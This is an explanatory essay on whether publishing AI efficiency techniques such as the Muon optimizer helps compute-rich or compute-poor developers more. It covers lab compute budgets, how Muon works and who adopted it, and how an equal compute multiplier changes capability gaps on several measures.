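# Whether publishing AI efficiency techniques such as the Muon optimizer favors developers with more compute

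## The question and the background it needs

An efficiency technique in machine learning lets a developer train an equally good AI model with less computing power. Researchers often publish such techniques as papers or open code, and anyone with the skill and the hardware can then try them. Muon is a recent example of an optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) to reduce its measured errors. Before Muon spread, most developers used an optimizer called AdamW.

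Developers with very different amounts of computing power can use Muon, including large American companies, Chinese start-ups and university groups. People disagree about which of them gains most from its publication. The answer matters to researchers deciding whether to publish, and to governments trying to slow a rival by limiting its supply of chips. It also matters for safety, because if the cost of a given ability keeps falling and the methods are public, much smaller groups, including some that nobody supervises, will be able to afford abilities that only the largest companies can afford today.

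### Compute, loss and the multiplier

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its speculative guess for o1, the OpenAI model that DeepSeek-R1 rivalled on some tests, is ten times as much.

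A language model predicts the next piece of a text, and training lowers its loss, which is its average prediction error. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. Some loss will always remain because no model can predict text perfectly. The rest, which more compute can remove, is called the reducible loss.

Loss falls with compute in a fairly regular way, and a scaling law is a fitted formula that describes the fall. A common form is

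L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. Researchers find A and α by training a series of smaller models and fitting the curve to the results. The exponent α is usually small, so each further improvement costs much more than the last. With α at 0.05, a value chosen here only for illustration, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the reducible loss.

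An efficiency technique shifts this curve. To measure the shift, researchers train models with and without the technique and compare the compute required to reach the same loss. The ratio between the two amounts is the compute multiplier, which some papers call the compute-equivalent gain. A newsletter post by Epoch AI on progress in AI software defines effective compute as the actual training compute times the multiplier.

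Suppose a developer has 10²⁴ FLOP available and adopts a technique with a multiplier of two. It can use 5 × 10²³ FLOP to train the model it had planned and save the other half. Or it can use all 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP under the old method. Its effective compute is then 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although its chips perform no more operations than before. Under the illustrative scaling law above, the second choice removes a little over 3% of the reducible loss.

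A factor of two is modest compared with the field's pace of progress. The post's author guesses that better algorithms and data together cut the compute needed for a given capability about ten-fold a year, with an 80% range from two-fold to fifty-fold. A two-fold multiplier therefore equals three to four months of ordinary progress at the central guess, or a full year at the slow end of the range. Much of that progress may also come from better training data, which companies seldom publish, so a public optimizer is only one of the reasons some developers are more efficient than others.

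### Who has how much

"Compute-rich" and "compute-poor" are relative terms, and developers' compute budgets cover more than training finished models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Many of those experiments are themselves small training runs, so a better optimizer can let a developer do more of them on the same budget. Developers also need compute for inference, which means running finished models for users, and a training technique doesn't directly reduce that need.

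The five American developers with the most compute have far more than almost everyone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures their capacity in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI processor. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about 1 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million. OpenAI's capacity had grown about 17-fold in two years, and the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing showed compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. These are promises of future spending and cannot be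 compared directly with a single year's budget.

No comparable chip counts exist for Chinese developers, but two start-ups, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), had to publish their accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI compared their compute spending with an estimate for Anthropic based on press reports. The three companies' figures cover different periods, so the last column scales each to twelve months, assuming constant spending.

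| Developer and period | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Both, scaled to a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | $6.8 billion |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | $240 million |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | $384 million |

By this estimate, Anthropic spent about eleven times as much as the two start-ups combined. Assuming a constant rate probably overstates Anthropic's spending a little, since a growing company spends more late in the year. For research and development alone, the ratio is lower, between seven and eight.

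More recent figures are less complete. The reporters Mo and Baptista noted that Zhipu's entire research and development budget, including staff, rose 36.6% to 2.1 billion yuan (a little over $300 million) in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's compute commitment for the year is about eighty times Zhipu's annualized budget.

China's biggest technology companies have much more compute than its start-ups. The research firm Rhodium Group expects 13 listed Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Even so, Rhodium puts the Chinese build-out at only 15% to 20% of the American one. Some start-ups are also trying to get more compute. *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Huxiu, reports that DeepSeek wants to spend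 about 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) within half a year and then raise as much again. If DeepSeek manages that and most of the money buys compute, its yearly rate of spending would come within a factor of four of OpenAI's.

Analysts disagree about why Chinese developers are short of compute. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US Congress in April 2026 that limited capital and American export controls on advanced chips both hold them back. Logan Wright, a co-author of the Rhodium report, expects lack of money to limit them more in the long run. A two-fold multiplier eases either shortage, because a training run with half the operations needs half the chip time and costs about half as much.

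University groups have even less compute. The best survey of them, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024), examined 650 notable models. Of the models in the top quarter for compute in their time, academic laboratories produced about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. The largest self-supervised model (the class that includes language models) from an academically led team used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest. The data end in 2022, before most of the growth in the leading companies' budgets, and universities are unlikely to have kept pace since.

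A tenfold difference in compute is therefore a reasonable round number for worked examples. It somewhat overstates the gap between the United States and China as a whole, and greatly understates the gap between OpenAI and either Zhipu or a university department.

### The argument in four premises

The simplest case for thinking that publication leaves the balance between developers alone has four premises:

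1. The technique multiplies everyone's compute by the same factor, whatever the size of the budget.
2. Publication lets everyone use the technique equally well.
3. A developer's capability, meaning what its models can do, rises with its effective compute.
4. Without publication, nobody would have had the technique.

Suppose a compute-rich developer has 10²⁵ FLOP, a compute-poor one has 10²⁴, and someone publishes a technique with a multiplier of two. Neither developer had the technique before (fourth premise), so the ratio of their effective compute was ten to one. Publication doubles both amounts (first two premises), to 2 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁴, and the ratio is still ten to one. The same is true for a multiplier of any size, because it cancels out of the ratio. Both developers can now build better models than before, and the richer one can still build the better model (third premise). *Keeping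 up with the GPTs* makes the same point about any trick that helps both sides equally: "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap."

This conclusion is about effective compute, which matters to most people only because it affects what models can do. The third premise is that capability rises with effective compute, but it doesn't specify how steeply. So while the ratio of effective compute stays at ten, the gap in capability may shrink, hold or grow, depending on whether it is measured in loss, test scores or months of delay.

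The premises are also idealizations, and some evidence already counts against each. Epoch AI's newsletter post warns that a technique may change the slope of the curve as well as shift it. The multiplier would then vary with the size of the budget, and the first premise would fail. The second premise is doubtful because applying a published technique takes resources, even if anyone can read the paper. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, which suggests that they have to experiment to find out what works despite having access to other people's published results.

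The third premise tends to be true but has exceptions. Epoch AI observes that the best American and Chinese models are not always the ones with the most training compute, and it considers Grok 3 and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, probably inefficient for their size. Also, only the compute that a developer uses for research and training helps its next model. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for those purposes and the rest to serve customers.

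With the same technique, multiplier and budgets, who benefits from publication depends on the fourth premise, which concerns what each developer would have had otherwise. If the richer developer had already found the technique and kept it secret, the ratio of effective compute would be twenty to one before publication and ten to one after, so the whole benefit would go to the poorer developer. If the poorer developer had found it and kept it secret, publication would raise the ratio from five to one to ten to one, which would benefit the richer developer.

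### Two opposing intuitions

Many people have a firm view on the question before seeing any of this arithmetic, and the two common views are opposites.

One argument is that an efficiency technique helps a developer more if it already has more compute. In the example above, the technique gives the poor developer the equivalent of another 10²⁴ FLOP and the rich developer the equivalent of another 10²⁵. Without the technique, the rich developer would have had to buy ten times as much hardware as the poor one to get its increase. The rich developer can also use its gain to build models that nobody could build before, while the poor developer's gain yields models of a kind that others already have. Epoch AI expects that companies able to run more of the best models will increasingly use them to speed up their own research, so the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stayed fixed.

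According to the other view, efficiency gains matter most to developers who are short of compute. A technique that doubles what compute can achieve lets a group with half the compute it needs carry out a project, while a company with a hundred times the necessary compute could do the project anyway. Developers with less compute also have more reason to look for savings and to risk untried methods, because their failed experiments cost many times less than failures at the largest scale. Supporters of this view can point to DeepSeek, which came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, the journalist Osmonbekov (2026) describes efficiency as a reason why Chinese developers have been catching up. American federal agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on the outputs of American models, but analysts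 told her that this is not the only explanation for the progress.

The two views contradict each other less directly than they seem to, because the first is about how many operations the technique is worth to each developer and the second is about how many projects it makes possible. DeepSeek's record is also weaker support for the second view than it seems, because DeepSeek was more efficient than its rivals, whereas a published technique is available to rivals too.

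## How Muon works and who adopted it

Because of how Muon works, a developer can get its full benefit only by training a model from scratch, with software that can handle whole weight matrices spread over many chips.

### From gradient to update

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A layer of the model uses a matrix to turn one list of numbers, its input, into another, its output. At each training step, a computer runs a batch of text through the model, measures the loss and calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if each weight increased. The simplest training method, gradient descent, then subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights.

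AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately. It divides a running average of the weight's recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. This calculation doesn't use the weights' arrangement in matrices. *The muon optimizer*, a course page from Bowdoin College, starts from the observation that it makes sense to keep the weights in the matrix shape they have in the model, and Muon depends on that shape.

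The name stands for "momentum orthogonalized by Newton-Schulz". Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, set out the procedure for a weight matrix W with gradient G as follows:

1. Momentum: M_t = μM_{t−1} + G_t. The matrix M is a fading sum of recent gradients, which evens out the noise between batches. The constant μ is usually 0.95.
2. Orthogonalization: O_t = NewtonSchulz(M_t). This keeps the directions in M and makes their strengths roughly equal.
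3. Update: W_t = W_{t−1} − ηO_t. The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

In practice, implementations orthogonalize G_t + μM_t instead of M_t, which gives the newest gradient a little more influence.

Muon differs from older optimizers by orthogonalizing its updates. Every matrix M sends a set of perpendicular input directions to a set of perpendicular output directions, stretching or shrinking each by a factor called a singular value. In symbols, M = UΣVᵀ, where V holds the input directions, U the output directions and Σ the singular values. If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, an update proportional to M changes the layer mainly in a few directions. Muon aims to use UVᵀ instead, which has the same directions but with every singular value equal to one.

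Computing U and V exactly is slow on AI chips. The Newton-Schulz method avoids it by using only matrix multiplication, the operation those chips do fastest. It first divides M by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so that no singular value exceeds one. It then applies this formula, usually five times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

The usual coefficients are a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. Because (XXᵀ)X equals UΣ³Vᵀ, the formula leaves the directions alone and changes each singular value x to

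f(x) = 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Suppose the momentum matrix has singular values of 18, 6 and 1. Its Frobenius norm is 19, because 18² + 6² + 1² = 19². Dividing by 19 and applying f five times gives these values:

| Step | Largest at the start | Middle | Smallest at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| After dividing by 19 | 0.947 | 0.316 | 0.053 |
| 1 | 0.753 | 0.944 | 0.181 |
| 2 | 1.046 | 0.758 | 0.594 |
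| 3 | 0.682 | 1.040 | 1.195 |
| 4 | 1.134 | 0.683 | 0.920 |
| 5 | 0.753 | 1.133 | 0.790 |

At the start, the strongest direction was 18 times as strong as the weakest. After five steps, no direction is more than about 1.5 times as strong as another. The values don't converge to one, because f(1) is about 0.70, but once they get near one they stay between roughly 0.68 and 1.20. The coefficients make the method faster but less precise, and a very small singular value grows almost 3.4-fold at each step. Even so, a value that starts at one thousandth reaches only about 0.47 after five steps.

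This imprecision seems to do little harm. Liu and colleagues found that ten steps gave a more accurate result than five but did not produce better models. *Convergence of Practical Muon* (2026) also found, in experiments on models with 124 million to 600 million parameters (weights), that large worst-case errors in the orthogonalization need not slow training.

It is less certain why equalizing the directions helps. One explanation is that ordinary updates neglect weak directions that still carry useful information. Liu and colleagues also give a geometric argument, taken from work by Jeremy Bernstein. If a change to a matrix may alter its output by no more than a fixed amount for any input of length one, the change proportional to UVᵀ lowers the loss fastest, at least for small steps. AdamW corresponds to a limit on changes to individual entries, which has less to do with how the layer uses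 the matrix. Liu and colleagues also compared the weights of two otherwise identical models and found that Muon had spread the singular values more evenly than AdamW in over 90% of the matrices. This confirms that Muon changes the weights in the intended way, but not that the more even spread causes the lower loss.

### Which weights stay on AdamW, and what Muon costs to run

Muon does not completely replace AdamW. AdamW still trains biases and normalization parameters, which are lists rather than matrices and so cannot be orthogonalized. Developers usually also use AdamW for two matrices, the embedding, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, and the output head, which turns the model's final numbers into predictions. *Convergence of Practical Muon* uses this standard division. Some developers exclude more components from Muon. Dial (2026), in *Architecture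 Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, describes a large open model in which a variant of Muon trains most matrices, while plain Adam (AdamW's predecessor) trains the embedding and several small components, including the router that selects which parts of the model process each token.

Muon needs less memory than AdamW for the weights it trains. It stores one extra number per weight, the momentum, while AdamW stores two running averages. At four bytes per number, Muon's extra storage is 4 gigabytes per billion weights instead of 8. The weights and gradients take up the same amount of memory with either optimizer.

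Muon adds little arithmetic to training. For a matrix whose shorter side is m and longer side is n, five Newton-Schulz steps take at most 30m²n operations, while ordinary training takes about 6mn operations per token. With B tokens in a batch, Muon therefore increases the arithmetic by a fraction of at most 5m/B. The largest model in Moonshot's scaling tests had matrices with a shorter side of 2,560 and batches of about 2.1 million tokens, so the increase was at most 0.6%. The share is higher in mixture-of-experts models because each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so each sub-network processes only part of the batch. In practice, Liu and colleagues put the time for the whole optimizer step at 1% to 3% of that for the rest of the training step.

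Engineering is a bigger obstacle to using Muon than arithmetic. Developers of large models divide the optimizer's stored numbers among many chips. With AdamW, each chip can update its own share of the weights without data from the others, but Muon needs the whole gradient matrix to orthogonalize it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese start-up where most of the paper's authors worked, wrote a version in which chips gather the pieces of each matrix, then run Newton-Schulz and keep only the part of the result they need. This version requires between 1 and 1.25 times as much communication between chips as AdamW. Moonshot released the code publicly, which saved later users a lot of work.

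### From a speed competition to large models

Muon came out of a contest to train a small model quickly. In May 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy's open code took 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a 124-million-parameter copy of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Keller Jordan, then an independent researcher, turned this into a public race to reach a loss of 3.28 on a standard collection of web text as fast as possible on the same eight chips. According to the record table in the contest's code repository, *modded-nanogpt*, better settings cut the time to 31.4 minutes in June. On 4 October 2024 Jordan and Bernstein introduced Muon, which cut the time to 24.9 minutes. Improvements to Muon a week later cut it to 22.3.

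By those times, Muon made training 1.26 times as fast at first and 1.41 times as fast after a week. According to the page for Muon's software package, the speedup is 1.35 times. The same page lists two other results: Muon cut the record for a well-known image-recognition task from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one chip, and someone used Muon to match GPT-2's largest version for $175 of compute.

In December 2024 Jordan and six collaborators described the method in a blog post, *Muon: An optimizer for hidden layers in neural networks*, rather than a conventional paper. Jordan later explained that he saw no connection between publishing good-looking results about an optimizer and whether it worked, and that he trusted only speed competitions. His reasoning has some force, because a researcher who compares a new optimizer with a badly tuned old one will find a gain that isn't real, whereas in an open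 race anyone can tune the old method and take the record back. But the race showed only which method was faster for one small model on one target. Muon was also just one of many improvements. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, contestants had reached 3 minutes by January 2025 and later 2 minutes 20 seconds, and many of the latest tricks had appeared only in the contest's code.

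Moonshot tested Muon on larger models and published the results in February 2025. It found that the original version's advantage shrank as models and training runs grew. Some weights kept growing until they exceeded the range in which the chips' 16-bit number format is precise. Moonshot's remedy was weight decay, a standard part of AdamW that Jordan's version had left out. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

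W_t = W_{t−1} − η(O_t + λW_{t−1})

where λ sets the strength of the decay. In a test on an 800-million-parameter model with 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount for that size, the original Muon improved faster at the beginning, but the version with weight decay finished with a lower loss than either the original or AdamW.

Moonshot's other change was to rescale each update so that the size of its typical entry doesn't depend on the matrix's shape. An orthogonalized matrix with sides A and B has min(A, B) singular values equal to one, so its squared entries add up to min(A, B). Spread over A × B entries, that makes the typical entry 1/√max(A, B). Without rescaling, a matrix with a longer side of 8,192 gets updates half the size of those for a matrix with a longer side of 2,048. Large matrices then learn too slowly, and small ones can become unstable. Moonshot multiplied each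 update by 0.2√max(A, B), which makes the typical entry about 0.2, close to what AdamW produces. In a small test, the loss was 2.789 with this scaling and 2.812 with one fixed scale for all matrices.

Matching AdamW's update size let developers with a well-tuned AdamW recipe switch to Muon and keep the same learning rate and weight decay, without searching for new values. Moonshot did so in its own scaling tests and reported that Muon needed only about half of AdamW's compute. Later work suggests that good settings do not transfer as well between model sizes. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, fitted a rule for the combined strength of learning rate and weight decay on two very small models trained with Muon. For a model about four times as large as the bigger of the two, the rule gave a value 1.3 to 1.5 times the best one. All three models had 15 million active parameters or fewer,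 so the size of the error at full scale is unknown.

Many developers who cannot afford to train a large model start from a free one and adapt it with a little extra training, called fine-tuning. When Moonshot fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a public model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Muon did slightly worse than Adam on all four tests, scoring 85.8 against 89.8 on one set of school mathematics problems. Muon showed an advantage when it was used for both the original training and the fine-tuning. A university group that only fine-tunes other people's models can therefore expect little benefit from using Muon, although it gains if Muon leads others to release better models.

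Moonshot ran into another problem with Muon while preparing to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model. Language models use attention to determine which earlier tokens matter for the next prediction. Each of many parallel attention heads computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier one, then multiplies the query by each key to get a score. Under Muon, some scores grew to extreme values, which can make the loss jump suddenly and ruin an expensive training run.

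Moonshot added a correction called QK-Clip to Muon and named the combined optimizer MuonClip. After each update, QK-Clip checks the highest attention score, S, that each head has produced. If S is above 100, it multiplies the head's query and key weights by √(100/S). For example, if S is 400, it halves both sets of weights, which would reduce that score to 100. Moonshot reported that it trained Kimi K2 with MuonClip on 15.5 trillion tokens without any jumps in the loss.

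### Who uses it

Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, nine months after Muon's first speed record, and had about 8,000 times as many parameters as the model used for that record. Zhipu released GLM-4.5, also trained with Muon, in the same month. DeepSeek trained its earlier large models with AdamW but used Muon for most of the weights in DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026.

Several American developers have also adopted it. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes three models that the start-up Arcee AI trained with Muon, the largest on 17 trillion tokens. Dial reports that Marin, a project that develops its models in the open, finished training its 535-billion-parameter model on 5 November 2026, using 18 trillion tokens.

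The largest publicly documented run is Microsoft's training of MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Microsoft AI (2026) described its training methods on 15 October. According to Xin, who copied Microsoft's tuning method, Microsoft used Muon to train the model's matrices, except for the embeddings. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* reports that the run took 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 processors.

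The table gives rough estimates of the compute these runs used. The estimate for Microsoft assumes the processors ran at a third of their rated speed. The others use a common rule of thumb of six operations per token for each parameter the model uses to process that token.

| Date | Developer | Model | Total parameters | Approximate training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Moonshot | Moonlight | 16 billion | 8 × 10²² |
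| July 2025 | Moonshot | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| July 2025 | Zhipu | GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| February 2026 | Arcee AI | Trinity Large | 400 billion | 1 × 10²⁴ |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 1 × 10²⁵ |
| October 2026 | Microsoft | MAI-Base-2 | 2.8 trillion | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| November 2026 | Marin | Marin 535B-A23B | 535 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The largest of these runs used about 500 times as much compute as the smallest. Developers with very different budgets have used Muon, which supports the premise that publishing a technique makes it available to both rich and poor developers. This doesn't show that they all save the same proportion of their compute. Their methods also weren't identical, since Moonshot added its clipping step and Marin used a variant that handles the size of the weights differently.

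Standard software has made adoption easier since then. PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building AI models, now includes Muon and lets users choose between Jordan's and Moonshot's methods of scaling updates. NVIDIA has added support for Muon to Megatron, its open software for training across thousands of chips. Moonshot had promised in its 2025 report to contribute its own distributed version to Megatron. A team that adopts Muon today can skip much of the engineering that Moonshot did, though it still has to find settings that suit its model.

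Much less is known about OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the five American developers with the most compute. OpenAI withheld the training method, model size and hardware from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Meta disclosed in July 2024 that it had trained Llama 3 with AdamW, but Muon did not yet exist. Jordan joined OpenAI after developing Muon, so the company has surely had the expertise to test it, but his move is not evidence that OpenAI trains its main models with Muon.

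It is therefore unclear whether any of the five relies on Muon for its best models. They may use it, may have tried it and kept AdamW, or may have a better, undisclosed optimizer. Their absence from the table doesn't favor any of these possibilities, because a company that doesn't disclose its optimizer would be absent in every case.

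## What an equal multiplier does to a capability gap

Suppose an efficiency technique doubles the effective compute of every developer who adopts it. If a poorer developer with a training budget of 10 units of compute and a richer one with 100 both adopt it, their effective compute rises to 20 and 200 units. The richer developer still has ten times as much as the poorer one, but the difference between them has doubled from 90 units to 180.

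What the developers' models can do depends on how capability rises with compute, which neither the ratio nor the difference captures. This relationship varies between measures of capability. The table shows how the same doubling affects several common measures.

| Measure | Poorer developer | Richer developer | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute (units) | 10 → 20 | 100 → 200 | 90 | 180 |
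| Reducible loss | 0.794 → 0.741 | 0.631 → 0.589 | 0.163 | 0.152 |
| Score on a hard test | 26.9% → 31.8% | 44.8% → 50.7% | 17.9 points | 18.9 points |
| Score on an easy test | 88.1% → 90.4% | 94.2% → 95.4% | 6.1 points | 5.0 points |
| Combined capability index | 2.00 → 2.12 | 2.39 → 2.50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Task length (minutes) | 60 → 82 | 171 → 234 | 111 | 152 |

### Loss

The table takes reducible loss to be C^(−0.1), where C is effective compute. The exponent 0.1 lies between the two published values, 0.057 and 0.155, that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) used in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. Doubling C multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.1), or 0.933, so each developer's reducible loss falls by 6.7%. The poorer developer has more loss left, so its loss falls by 0.053, compared with 0.042 for the richer developer. The gap between them also shrinks by 6.7%. It would shrink by about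 4% with an exponent of 0.057 and about 10% with 0.155.

It's hard to say what a loss gap of this size means in practice. Gundlach and colleagues interpret the gap in terms of how much text an ideal observer would have to see to tell which of two models predicts it better. That amount is inversely proportional to the gap, so in this example it rises by about 7%, meaning the two models have become slightly harder to tell apart as predictors of ordinary text. But a small difference in average loss can hide a large difference in ability. Arithmetic, for instance, makes up only a tiny share of ordinary text, yet a model has to learn its rules to predict that share well.

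### Test scores

Scores on a test usually follow an S-curve as compute grows. They start near zero (or near the score from guessing), climb quickly and level off near 100%. Log-odds are one way to describe such a curve. If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above. The example assumes that log-odds rise by 0.79 for each tenfold increase in compute, or about 0.24 for each doubling. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated this rate for a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

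On the hard test in the table, the poorer developer's model starts with log-odds of −1 and the richer one's with −0.21, or scores of about 27% and 45%. On the easy test they start at 2 and 2.79, or about 88% and 94%. Both models' log-odds rise by 0.24 on both tests. That rise adds most to scores near 50%, so the richer developer's model gains more on the hard test and the poorer developer's model gains more on the easy one.

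With these numbers, doubling compute leaves the gap unchanged when the poorer developer starts with a score of about 37% and the richer one with about 57%. The gap widens if their scores start lower and narrows if they start higher.

Exactly where gaps begin to narrow depends on the shape of the curve. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) derive a slightly different curve from the loss. If a correct answer requires T correct tokens in a row, and the reducible loss per token is L, the chance of getting them all right is roughly e^(−LT). This curve is steepest at a score of 37%, so gaps would begin to narrow earlier than on a log-odds curve.

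On either curve, a gap on a new and difficult test tends to widen before it narrows. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted an S-curve to scores on MMLU, an older exam-style test, and compared a developer with a fast-growing budget to one with a fixed budget. The richer developer's advantage lasted longer when a model had to answer two or five questions correctly to complete a task.

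### A combined index

Any single test soon becomes so easy that it no longer separates the best models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on each test depends on the model's capability minus the test's difficulty, and that the score follows an S-curve as this difference grows. They then fitted the capabilities and difficulties to 1,324 scores from 179 models. This puts the original GPT-4 at 1.60 on the scale and GPT-5 at 2.65.

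Among models trained with the same methods and data, the index rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The average slope is 0.168 per unit of natural logarithm, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.39 and a doubling adds 0.12. Both developers in the table therefore gain 0.12 and stay 0.39 apart, a gap about 70% as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

The slope comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and the separate estimates range from 0.12 to 0.20. A different slope would change the size of the gap, but an equal multiplier would still leave that gap unchanged. A nonlinear relationship would be a bigger problem for this result, and four models per generation allow only a limited test for one.

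### Task length

The research organization METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete half the time, where length is how long skilled people need for the task. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that this length grows as effective compute to the power 0.454. If the poorer developer's model can handle one-hour tasks, a richer developer with ten times the effective compute would have a model that can handle tasks of 2 hours 51 minutes. Doubling both developers' effective compute multiplies both lengths, and the gap between them, by 1.37.

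Ho and colleagues' results imply faster growth. They found that task length rises exponentially with their index. Combining that with the index's slope gives an exponent of about 0.62, which would make the gap 1.54 times as large. The gap widens under both estimates, but neither rests on much data. Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models and inferred many of the task lengths from other tests. They also found weak evidence that the exponent falls as compute grows. A steep enough fall would reverse the result, and two families are too few to rule that out. For example, if the exponent is 0.454 at the poorer developer's original budget and halves with each tenfold increase in compute, the gap would narrow slightly.

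It may seem odd that the gap in task length can widen while the gap in loss narrows, since both come from the same models. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain how this happens. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing H steps is p^H. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is then

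H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If s, the required chance of completing the whole task, is 50%, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time can complete a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time can complete about 138. Halving an already small error rate doubles the length of the task a model can complete.

This formula applies to the two developers if errors per step fall with compute at the same rate as the loss. Suppose the poorer developer's model makes an error on 1% of steps and the richer one's on 0.794%. The doubling lowers these rates to 0.933% and 0.741%, which narrows the gap in accuracy per step from 0.206 to 0.192 percentage points. But the number of steps the models can complete rises from 69 to 74 for the poorer developer and from 87 to 93 for the richer one, so the gap in steps widens from 17.9 to 19.2.

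Real models don't make errors at a constant rate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model's chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. This was partly because models became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier errors, though models that reasoned before answering didn't have this weakness. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, as one would expect from the formula, although their first-turn accuracy was nearly the same.

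### The general rule

All these results follow from one rule. Let x be the natural logarithm of effective compute and g(x) the capability it produces, on a scale where higher is better. The poorer developer is at a and the richer one at b, with b greater than a. Multiplying compute by a factor M adds the same amount, m = ln M, to both. The change in the gap is

[g(b + m) − g(a + m)] − [g(b) − g(a)]

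which can be rearranged as

[g(b + m) − g(b)] − [g(a + m) − g(a)]

This is the richer developer's gain minus the poorer developer's. If g is smooth, it equals the integral of g′(b + s) − g′(a + s) over s from 0 to m, where g′ is the slope of g.

If g is convex, meaning that it gets steeper as x increases, the slope at b + s is greater than the slope at a + s, so the integral is positive and the gap widens. If g is concave, meaning that it gets flatter, the integral is negative and the gap narrows. If g is a straight line, the slopes are equal and the gap stays the same. The proof works for any multiplier above one and any two budgets, as long as g keeps the same kind of curvature from a to b + m. An S-curve is convex in its lower half and concave in its upper half. When two developers are on opposite sides of the middle, the rule doesn't determine whether the gap widens or narrows, and one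 has to compare their gains directly.

When capability is a power of compute, C^k, multiplying every developer's compute by M makes the gap M^k times as large. If M is 2, the gap in compute doubles and the gap in task length becomes 1.37 times as large. Loss, where lower is better, has a negative exponent, so its gap shrinks to 0.933 times its original size.

Diminishing returns to compute don't necessarily help whoever is behind, though people often argue that they do. The rule concerns the logarithm of compute, so the gap narrows only if each successive doubling adds less than the last. That is true of loss and of high test scores, but not of task length at the estimated exponents. Doubling compute lengthens tasks by only 37%, and each extra unit of compute adds less than the one before. The gap in task length still widens, because the technique gives the richer developer the equivalent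 of 100 extra units and the poorer one only 10.

### Many multipliers in a row

As techniques accumulate, their equal multipliers must eventually close the gap on any measure with a ceiling, such as a test score, because both developers approach the same ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues prove that this gap closes even if the richer developer's compute keeps growing exponentially faster than the poorer one's. They call measures with this property "meek" and all others "mighty". The name "meek" comes from the earlier paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which argued that models with small budgets would approach the performance of the best models.

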